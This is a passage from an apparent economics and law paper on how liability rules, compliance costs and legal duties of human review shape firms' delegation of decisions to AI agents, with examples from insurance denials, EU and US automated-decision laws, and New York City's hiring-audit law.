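Many people harmed by a decision never challenge it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that in 2023 private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover all denials, not only those involving AI. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate doesn't show that 80% of all denials were mistakes.

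But the low appeal rate reduces what an insurer gains from checking. Suppose it wrongly refuses to pay for a $10,000 treatment. If 12% of such patients appeal and all who appeal win, the insurer keeps an average of $8,800 per mistake. Having a reviewer catch the mistake would cost the insurer the reviewer's pay and the $8,800. To remove the gain, the insurer would have to pay each patient who wins about $83,000, but damages for breach of contract normally cover only the loss.

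Contracts can also move the loss to someone else. A firm's terms may limit what customers can claim, or a developer may agree to reimburse the firm. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI software produced. The promise makes customers less worried about using the software and gives Microsoft more reason to prevent infringement.

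Finally, a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a company with $1 million in assets has an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $10,000, but the company can expect to lose only $1,000. Its *s* is therefore 0.1 unless it carries insurance.

These problems can combine. If 40% of the home insurer's victims claim, three-quarters of those claimants win, and the developer reimburses a third of the payments, the insurer bears only 20% of the harm. The formula for *a*\*, with *β* at 1.5, implies that the insurer would then leave a third of cancellations unchecked. It would check every cancellation if it bore at least 40% of the harm, and none if it bore 10% or less.

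### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

Liability gives deployers a reason to check an agent's work or developers a reason to build a better agent, depending on who has to pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, an expert, such as a doctor, asks an AI system whether to take a risky action, such as surgery. The answer is right if the AI is reliable and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The expert can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations. The developer can invest in making the AI more reliable, but the expert cannot see how much it has invested. If the surgery goes badly, it harms the patient and damages the expert's reputation.

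If the operator (here, the expert) is liable, the expert takes the whole harm into account and checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer does not invest in improvements, because customers won't pay more for improvements they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert often has less reason to check because the developer pays when the expert follows a bad recommendation.

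De Chiara and colleagues plot a case in which harm to the patient is 20 units, damage to the expert's reputation is 4, and a check costs 0.2. With these values, a liable expert refuses to act on the AI's advice if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks favourable advice if it is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and follows it without checking above 89%. If the developer is liable instead, the expert never checks.

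In this example, operator liability produces the larger total benefit when the AI's starting reliability is below about 65%. Above 65%, developer liability is better because the developer's investment is worth more than the expert's checks. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

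Here, pay affects checking much less than liability does. A 20% increase in the cost of a check lowers the point at which a liable expert stops checking from 89% to 87%, while moving liability to the developer ends checking altogether.

The model has one developer, and whoever is liable pays for all the harm. The result also depends on customers being unable to see how accurate the AI is. If they could, operator liability alone would produce both the right investment and the right amount of checking, which is an argument for independent testing. De Chiara and colleagues relate this to work by Hay and Spier (2005) on ordinary products, where users should pay for harm if they can afford to, and the manufacturer may need to cover what they cannot.

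The AI that De Chiara and colleagues study only gives advice, but a clerk deciding whether to approve an agent's cancellation faces a similar choice. Langlais and Li (2025), in *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, study a robot that may injure third parties and whose users choose whether it runs autonomously or under human control. Both the maker and the users can take precautions, and the legal rule depends on the mode. The maker, a monopoly, decides how much to invest in autonomy.

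Langlais and Li find that no combination of rules is always best. The effects on output and autonomy depend on the size of the market, but extensive use of strict liability is never the best option. This weakens the case for applying strict liability to everyone. However, the result is about a monopoly and may not hold for AI agents, which several competing developers sell.

When developers are liable for harm an agent causes, they can pass the cost on to deployers by raising prices. But the increase is the same for each action whether or not the deployer reviews it, so it gives deployers no reason to review more of the work.

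### The case for ordinary tort law, and its limits

Tort law governs compensation for wrongful harm, mostly between people who have no contract with each other. Herbosch argues that it can handle AI agents with modest changes, because agents resemble traditional products more than many scholars assume. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. In principle, he would hold them strictly liable, except where a deployer knowingly accepted the risk or the AI greatly benefits other people.

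Herbosch would hold deployers more responsible the more they know about a system. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should answer for the result. He would expect less of someone using a system too complex for them to understand, such as a self-driving car. He also suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for many more failures.

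The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released or monitored its system.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers negligence, partly because it takes better account of an activity's benefits to other people. To make claims easier to prove, he proposes letting a victim reach a jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

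But Ramakrishnan sees problems that no liability rule can fully solve. Liability can discourage a developer from investigating its models' dangers, because the findings may become evidence for future claimants. Very large harms could also bankrupt the developer, so the threat of damages deters it less. If it has already caused such a harm and expects a ruinous judgment, it may even take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, which he calls a "gamble for resurrection". He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but concludes that regulators must require safety work before harm occurs.

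His argument concerns developers, though the first problem could affect deployers too. The home insurer needs to audit its agent's cancellations to estimate *h*. If the audit finds a high error rate and the insurer continues anyway, the audit becomes the customer's strongest evidence in court. Courts can reduce this problem by treating missing records as evidence against the firm.

### What California and the European Union have changed

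California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under this section, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The home insurer could not escape liability by blaming its agent, but it could still argue that the mistake was unforeseeable or did not cause the loss, or that someone else was partly at fault.

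The law firm Baker Botts, in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, stresses that AB 316 does not impose strict liability, and thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected such a defence in 2024, when Air Canada argued that a chatbot that had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares was a separate legal entity. AB 316 therefore makes the law clearer but probably raises *s* only slightly. It doesn't help victims who don't know they have a claim or can't prove carelessness.

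The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes some claims easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claim is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

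Developers cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. That liability also does not fall if someone else, such as a deployer that failed to check, contributed to the harm. A deployer can count as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies one.

However, the Directive covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It covers a customer whose family photographs are deleted by an agent, but generally not one whose insurance policy is wrongly cancelled, because that loss is financial. Mistakes in much of the work that firms give to agents, such as paying refunds and setting prices, also cause financial loss.

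The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under some conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. Victims of purely financial harm must therefore rely on their contracts and on national law.

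### The lawsuits against health insurers

The best-known American case against a deployer concerns a prediction tool, not an AI agent. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that the company used it to deny care. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes the first plaintiff's case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

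The families brought several kinds of claim, including a form of negligence and insurance bad faith. In February 2025, the judge ruled that federal Medicare law overrode most of them, as AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* reports. Claims for breach of contract and of the duty to deal in good faith survived. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept promises in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

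This basis for liability is narrow because the surviving claims depend on who made the decisions, not on how often they were wrong. An insurer whose policies made no such promise might face no equivalent claim, even if it used the same tool in the same way. Other insurers could respond to the case by changing their policy wording instead of their review process.

UnitedHealth denies the allegation, saying in the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025) that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions. The court refused the company's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in the named plaintiffs' cases. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists new scheduling orders in September 2026, almost three years after the lawsuit began. Humana faces a similar case over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over a different system.

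### When a reviewer takes the blame

UnitedHealth's defence depends on what the physicians did. A firm can put a person's name on each decision without giving that person a real chance to prevent mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

The allegations against the insurers show how this could happen. Potter writes that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The complaint against Cigna alleges that its doctors signed off on denials in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor on $150 an hour would cost about 4 cents per signature. Such a quick review would catch almost no mistakes, but the insurer could still say that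 a doctor made the decision.

Naming a reviewer doesn't usually relieve an employer of liability, since employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. The reviewer is more useful as evidence that the firm took care, and Baker Botts advises deployers to consider keeping records of human oversight for this purpose. If courts accept a reviewer's signature as proof of care, *s* falls while *h* stays the same.

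Reviewers may still have their own reasons to check an AI agent's work, since a doctor could lose a licence and a clerk could lose a job even if the firm or the developer pays the damages. De Chiara and colleagues' model supports this when the expert has enough to lose. With the values in their chart, however, when the developer is liable, the expert's own loss would have to rise from 4 units to more than 14 before the expert ever checked.

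They also consider a rule that makes the operator liable unless the operator checks the AI's recommendation, in which case the developer pays. The rule produces more checking, but some of it is useless. If nobody can prove what a check found and the operator's reputation is not much at stake, the operator may find a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because having checked is enough to shift the blame. For low-risk activities, operators who are bad at spotting errors are also more likely to check only for protection, because they seldom find anything and so seldom lose the protection.

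A reviewer's fear of blame is therefore most likely to prevent harm when the reviewer has time to examine each case and authority to refuse it, and the firm records the reviewer's findings. Courts could require all three, in which case an approval log showing one signature a second would be evidence of carelessness.

### Evidence from medicine, aviation and driving

No known study measures how liability affects firms' use of AI agents. Research on earlier products suggests that liability can encourage or discourage new technology.

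Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) linked US state laws limiting healthcare providers' liability to less patenting of medical devices. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes treatment safer. Similarly, an insurer that had to pay for its AI agent's mistakes might buy better tools for checking the agent.

Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect further up the supply chain. When liability risk rose sharply for American suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants, patenting of implants fell substantially. Implants were a small market for these suppliers, so the possible damages were large compared with the sales they would lose by leaving it.

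An AI developer could be in a similar position. It might earn about 5 cents from an average agent request. If each cancellation took one request and the developer had to cover the home insurer's $2.50 of expected harm, it would have to charge about 50 times as much or stop insurers from using the agent for cancellations. A large price rise might be right for dangerous work, but if the developer couldn't tell dangerous requests from safe ones, it would have to charge everyone more.

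Evidence from aviation gives some support to the worry that users take less care when manufacturers pay for accidents. In 1994, the United States exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from most liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to crash after passing that age, and that pilots and owners behaved more cautiously. This is close to the effect De Chiara and colleagues predict. But pilots risk their own lives, while a firm that stops checking its AI agent may put only its customers at risk. Moving liability away from AI developers would therefore help only if deployers had to pay instead.

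Drivers may respond to liability too. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found more traffic deaths in US states that adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, although other researchers have found no such effect.

These studies measure patents and accidents rather than decisions to delegate work to a machine, and they concern physical injuries, which victims usually notice. They are evidence that liability changes behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much it would change the use of agents, particularly where the harm is one victims may not notice, such as a wrong price or a wrongly refused claim.

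### Whether more liability would slow unsafe uses or useful ones

If a firm received all the benefits of an agent and paid for all the harm, it would use the agent only where the benefits were larger. Raising *s* would then stop only uses that do more harm than good. This changes when other people share the benefits, as these made-up figures per action show. Extra harm means harm beyond what a human worker would cause.

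| Firm's saving | Benefit to others | Extra harm | Worthwhile overall? | Used if *s* is 0.2? | Used if *s* is 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0 | $2.50 | No | Yes | No |
| $2.00 | $0 | $0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $2.50 | Yes | Yes | No |

Full liability stops the harmful use in the first row but not the safe use in the second. It also stops the use in the third row, where $1 of the benefit goes to other people. Herbosch raises this problem for products such as self-driving cars, where today's buyers won't pay for future safety benefits, and suggests spreading the cost through compulsory insurance schemes or subsidies.

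The law can also discourage useful delegation by treating agents more harshly than the people they replace. Suppose clerks' mistakes cause $4 of harm per decision and an agent's cause $2.50. If the insurer that uses them must pay for all of the agent's harm but only 20% of the clerks', it pays $1.70 more per decision with the agent, even though the agent causes $1.50 less harm. The insurer might therefore keep the clerks, which would leave customers worse off. A rule that makes evidence easier to obtain for both kinds of mistake would avoid this.

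The case for raising *s*, the share of the harm that the firm pays for, is strongest for decisions such as insurance denials, where the firm keeps most of the savings and few victims complain. Higher awards for harm that firms usually get away with, or automatic compensation when an audit finds a mistake, would target this problem better than strict liability for every developer. They would also make the most difference where firms now pay very little. In the cancellation example, the insurer checks nothing when its share is 10% and everything when its share is 40%, so raising the share to 100% adds no further checks.

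## Compliance costs and legal duties of human review

Unlike liability costs, the costs of compliance arise even if a firm's agent never makes a mistake. They encourage delegation when the legal duties come from employing people, and discourage it when the duties come from automating decisions about customers or job applicants. Duties to monitor and report also create office work, which a firm can give to an agent.

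### Three kinds of compliance cost

Rules about employing people make labour more expensive, and they make agents more attractive because they don't apply to them. European employers must give staff at least 11 hours' rest a day and record the hours they work. In New York City, a fast-food restaurant that changes a worker's shift with less than two weeks' notice owes that worker between $10 and $75.

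If such rules add $1 an hour to the cost of a clerk in the clothes shop, processing a refund by hand costs 8 cents more and checking the agent's work costs 3 cents more. As with a general rise in pay, the shop then has more reason to use an agent and to check less of its work. The rules also matter more at some hours, such as at night. If the agent handles refunds at 3 a.m., the shop must pay someone to check them then, hold them until morning or let them through unchecked.

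Rules about automated decisions raise the cost of delegating to AI agents. A lender that lets an agent decide on loans may have to assess the system's risks, tell applicants about it, keep records, explain refusals and offer an appeal to a person. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which jobs to automate, also includes the cost of possible future rules. A firm that removes its reviewers today may have to bring them back if the law later requires human review, which would be most expensive if it had dismissed them and had to recruit and train replacements.

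Some laws reserve certain decisions for people. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company audits, where AI can draft the numbers but only a chartered accountant can certify the financial statements. This requirement does not limit how much of the preparation AI can do.

Reporting duties can increase delegation because they create paperwork. Banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring software and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Even allowing for reports that covered several alerts, most reviews led to no report. For each of these alerts, an investigator may still have to read the account's history and write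 down why the activity looks innocent. An agent can do much of this work, and banks with more alerts to clear save more by using one.

This prediction is based on costs, since the survey predates AI agents. Cheaper paperwork could also create an externality. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a suspicious transaction, but generally pays no penalty for an unnecessary report. If an agent makes reports almost free to write, the bank has reason to file more of them, which the authorities then have to read.

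Lawmakers disagree about how far banks may delegate anti-money-laundering checks. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, exempts controls against money laundering. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention in any automated decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer.

### Fixed costs and costs per decision

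A fixed compliance cost for each system matters less the more a firm uses the system. If a risk assessment and its paperwork cost $20,000 a year, a lender with 1,000 loan applications a year pays $20 for each, while a lender with a million pays 2 cents. The cost may lead the small lender to keep its staff, but it will hardly affect the large lender's decision.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that, for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, suppliers would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At €1 per check, that oversight budget would pay for at most 22 checks a day. The estimate is therefore plausible for a system that people watch and occasionally correct, but far too low for a busy agent if a person has to check every decision.

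In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants looser rules, but its complaint is fair, because without an estimate it is hard to tell whether the rules would burden small firms much more than large ones.

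Small firms can share some of the fixed costs. New York City lets employers that use the same hiring software pool their data for the audits it requires, and Colorado's law requires developers to give deployers the documents that deployers need to comply. A firm that buys a ready-made agent may therefore pay much less than one that builds its own.

A cost per decision, such as sending each applicant a notice, gives large firms less of an advantage. It most affects uses that save little per decision. An extra 20 cents hardly matters to a lender that saves $10 per application, but it makes a use that saves 15 cents unprofitable. Savings that small are usually worth pursuing only at high volume.

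Like the agent's running cost, a fixed compliance cost has no effect on *a*\*. A cost per decision changes *a*\* only if the firm can avoid it by having a person review the decision. If legal duties add a cost *n* to each unreviewed decision and nothing to reviewed ones, the cheapest unreviewed share becomes

*a*\* = (*c* − *n* − *sh*) / (2*βsh*).

The duty has the same effect on *a*\* as reducing the review cost by *n*. In the original clothes shop, a duty costing 20 cents would lower the unreviewed share from 78% to 56%.

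### When the law treats a decision as automated

Most laws on automated decisions cover serious matters such as jobs, housing and credit, so they don't apply to decisions such as whether to refund a torn coat. Any of the rules below could apply to a lender that uses an AI system to assess loan applicants, depending on where it operates.

| Rule | What brings a loan decision under it | Can human review take the decision outside the rule? | Applies from |
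|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Software alone makes the decision, or produces a score that largely determines it | Yes, if the reviewer has real influence | May 2018 |
| California's privacy regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if the review meets set conditions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | The software's output is more than a minor factor and affects the result | Not while the output still affects the result | 1 January 2027 |
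| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system assesses a person's creditworthiness | No | 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are prohibited in principle, whether or not the person objects (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). But the law firm TLT lists broad exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or allowed by EU or national law. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

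The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the definition of a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant who had a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision, because a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If the court had accepted this argument, the lender could have said that a person had decided, and the agency that had in effect determined the outcome would have owed the applicant no explanation.

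California's rules apply to technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Firms covered by the rules must notify people before using such technology for a significant decision and generally let them opt out or appeal to a person. An earlier draft also covered technology that facilitated a decision. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to the narrower definition because the right to opt out now appears to apply only where software fully replaces a person's judgement. The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to AI from the rules, but explained that they still cover AI that meets the definition.

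Colorado has shifted from regulating AI systems to regulating decisions. Its 2024 AI law would have required firms to take reasonable care with high-risk systems and assess their impact every year. The state postponed that law, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 before it took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

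Under the new law, a lender must tell applicants that it uses the technology. If the lender refuses a loan, it has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the applicant can then ask for a human review. The change removed a fixed cost that would have burdened small firms most, but kept costs that rise with the number of decisions.

The cost of appeals depends on how often the agent refuses applications. If a lender refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants, 12% of those refused ask for a review and each review takes half an hour at $30 an hour, reviews cost 54 cents per application. The law requires reviews only "to the extent commercially reasonable". As with the Learned Hand test, higher pay for reviewers could therefore weaken the legal duty as well as the firm's own reasons to check.

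The details could still change before January. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI that could delay the law, and consumer groups including EPIC want the state to strengthen its draft rules. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, because the state has offered only a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

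The EU AI Act instead regulates the system, whoever makes the final decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites the Commission's estimate that its high-risk rules would cover 5% to 15% of AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Except for some uses of biometric identification, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each decision beforehand. An agent could therefore have an *a* of 1 and still comply, although Article 22 might separately restrict what it decides.

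These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### How each law treats a nominal reviewer

If a law exempts decisions that a person has reviewed, a firm can save money by only pretending to review them. If such a law covered the clothes shop's refunds, a clerk on $30 an hour who spent ten seconds clicking "approve" would cost the shop 8 cents, less than the 20-cent duty on an unreviewed refund. The cheapest policy would then be to check 31% of refunds properly and give the other 69% a nominal approval. The law would reduce the share of refunds without a real check from 78% to 69%, rather than to the 56% it would reach without nominal approvals, and the shop's records would show that a person had reviewed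 every refund.

Under the GDPR, regulators and courts look at what the reviewer contributes. European data protection authorities state in their guidance that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had looked at the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

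The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder to pretend that a human made the decision, because a score can count as a decision even if someone at a different company signs the refusal. The ruling's implications are less clear when the agent and the reviewer are in the same firm, but a court could reasonably treat the agent's recommendation as the decision if the reviewer almost always followed it without looking at anything else.

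Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes an exemption for decisions made with "human involvement". California's definition requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This strict test excludes sham reviews, such as a ten-second click, but may not lead to more real ones. If a proper review of a loan costs $5 and the notices and appeals required without it cost less, the lender has no financial reason to choose the review.

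Colorado's law leaves little incentive to add a reviewer, since it applies as long as the software's output still influences the result. When an applicant appeals, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". That last condition will be hard to enforce, because even a careful reviewer would agree with an accurate system nearly every time. The time spent on each case and the documents the reviewer opened would be better evidence of a real review than the rate of agreement.

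A Colorado lender can instead limit its software to summarising or organising information for a person. The law exempts such tools provided they give no score, recommendation or similar inference that materially influences the outcome. This could reduce delegation if staff then decide for themselves. However, a summary that leaves out an applicant's second income may influence the decision as much as a low score would.

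Adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt a lender from the AI Act's rules, but could still make its oversight look better than it is. Article 14 addresses this by requiring developers to help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on developers, since working conditions also cause over-reliance. For example, a reviewer who has ten seconds per case doesn't have time to act on an on-screen warning.

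### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence of how firms respond to a legal threshold comes from New York City, although it concerns screening software, not AI agents. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual independent audit for race and gender bias, publish it and notify applicants.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those a person reached. An employer that gives an algorithm's score slightly more weight than an interview therefore needs an audit, which a rival using the same software can avoid by weighting the two equally.

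For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published audits. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some will have used no automated tool, and others may have notified people only after they applied. The sample also consisted largely of firms that hire graduates of one university. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, because each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool and outsiders cannot check.

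Audits remained scarce after the first few months. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, even though an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Such software often includes automated screening, but not always of a kind the law covers.

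Employers risked little by ignoring the law. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate could reach $547,500 a year. An employer would expect a $20,000 audit to save money only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was at least 4%. But enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants seldom know how software has ranked them. Publishing an audit with bad results could also help someone sue for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

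In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller confirmed that enforcement of Local Law 144 was weak, calling it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, most of their complaints never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found little wrong, but the Comptroller identified 17 potential violations among the same companies.

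The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, so employers that have wrongly decided the law does not apply to them still face little risk.

Some employers seem to have changed their behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) cites a lawyer who said that some employers had stopped using AI tools. The article also cites the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, who says that many companies avoid the law by claiming some human involvement. These anecdotes match the two predicted responses, to stop using the tool or to add a reviewer, but do not show how common either was.

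### What managers said when told about regulation

The only randomised evidence in this area comes from August 2019, before firms had anything like today's agents. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and wholesale, and transport. All of them read that many companies were already using AI. A control group of one fifth then read about general concerns such as bias and privacy, while the others read about one of four kinds of regulation. All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year.

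Managers planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 processes. Those who read about a proposed federal law requiring firms to disclose details of their AI systems planned to use it in 0.55 fewer processes than the control group, a fall of about 16%. Reading about plans by their own industry's regulator had no statistically significant effect. But a reminder of laws that already applied, such as negligence and employment law, reduced planned use at least as much as reading about the proposed federal law did.

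That result makes it difficult to attribute the 16% to compliance costs, because the managers had only been reminded of existing law, which had not become more expensive to follow. The experiment probably measured their worry about legal trouble more than any calculation of what compliance would cost.

Managers who read about the proposed law also moved about 3% of their AI budget into planning, mostly from staff training and ready-made software. Planned AI use fell more clearly at firms with revenue below $10 million, as would be expected if compliance is partly a fixed cost. The published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the trade-off between ethical awareness and adoption. The researchers' summary for the Brookings Institution, *How does information about AI regulation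 affect managers' choices?*, stresses that the study measured intentions, not behaviour.

### Whether rules change delegation or only adoption

The managers' experiment counted the processes in which a firm would use AI, and the New York studies counted published documents. Neither recorded what share of a system's decisions a person checked. No known study shows that a legal rule changed this share, rather than whether a firm bought or used the technology.

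The rules that start in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027 could be used to test this cost comparison. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states as having "vastly different thresholds". A lender can avoid California's rules by having a person properly review each decision, but Colorado's rules still apply if the software influences the result. If the cost comparison is right, human review should increase more in California. Because California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law, researchers could also compare lenders just above and below that law's revenue limit.

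Researchers would need lenders' approval logs from before and after that date, including how long each review took. If the number of reviews rose but most took only a few seconds, the rule would have changed how lenders kept records more than how they made decisions.

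## Whether delegation is outrunning human oversight

Oversight falls behind when agents' actions become more numerous or harder to check faster than people get better at catching serious errors in them. For example, three clerks might just keep up with reviewing the refunds made by the clothes shop's agent. If the number of refunds doubles and the shop hires only one more clerk, a third of refunds go out unreviewed. The shop can also fall behind at a constant volume if the agent's mistakes become harder to spot, because the clerks still check every refund but catch fewer errors.

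A more reliable agent needs less checking, so a rise in unchecked actions is not always a problem. A proper test would track how many actions agents take, what share of their serious errors people catch, and how much damage is done by those they miss. No known dataset covers all three. The clearest evidence is on the number of actions. Borri and colleagues' figures for the OpenRouter marketplace imply that tokens from responses calling an outside tool grew at least 180-fold in the year to September 2026. New customers probably account for some of that growth, and many of the actions were trivial, such as opening a file. But the number of people able to check agents' work cannot have grown nearly as fast.

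### A model in which checking falls behind

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that firms' own cost comparisons will lead to too little oversight. In their model, the cost of automating a task is how hard it is to automate, divided by the available computing power and reusable knowledge, so every task becomes cheaper to automate as AI improves. Firms give a task to agents once this cost falls below the wage.

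The cost of checking a task follows a different formula:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience.

The longer it takes to learn whether work was good, the more it costs to have someone vouch for it, because that person remains responsible until the outcome is known. This holds even if reading the work takes only an hour. The wait can range from milliseconds, for a programmer checking whether code compiles, to years, for an investor who has bought a company. Experience lowers the cost by helping the reviewer predict the outcome. A firm checks a task only if the cost is within its budget for checking that task.

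The table gives an example with 100 tasks and made-up figures, on the assumption that mistakes take longest to become apparent in the tasks that are hardest to automate.

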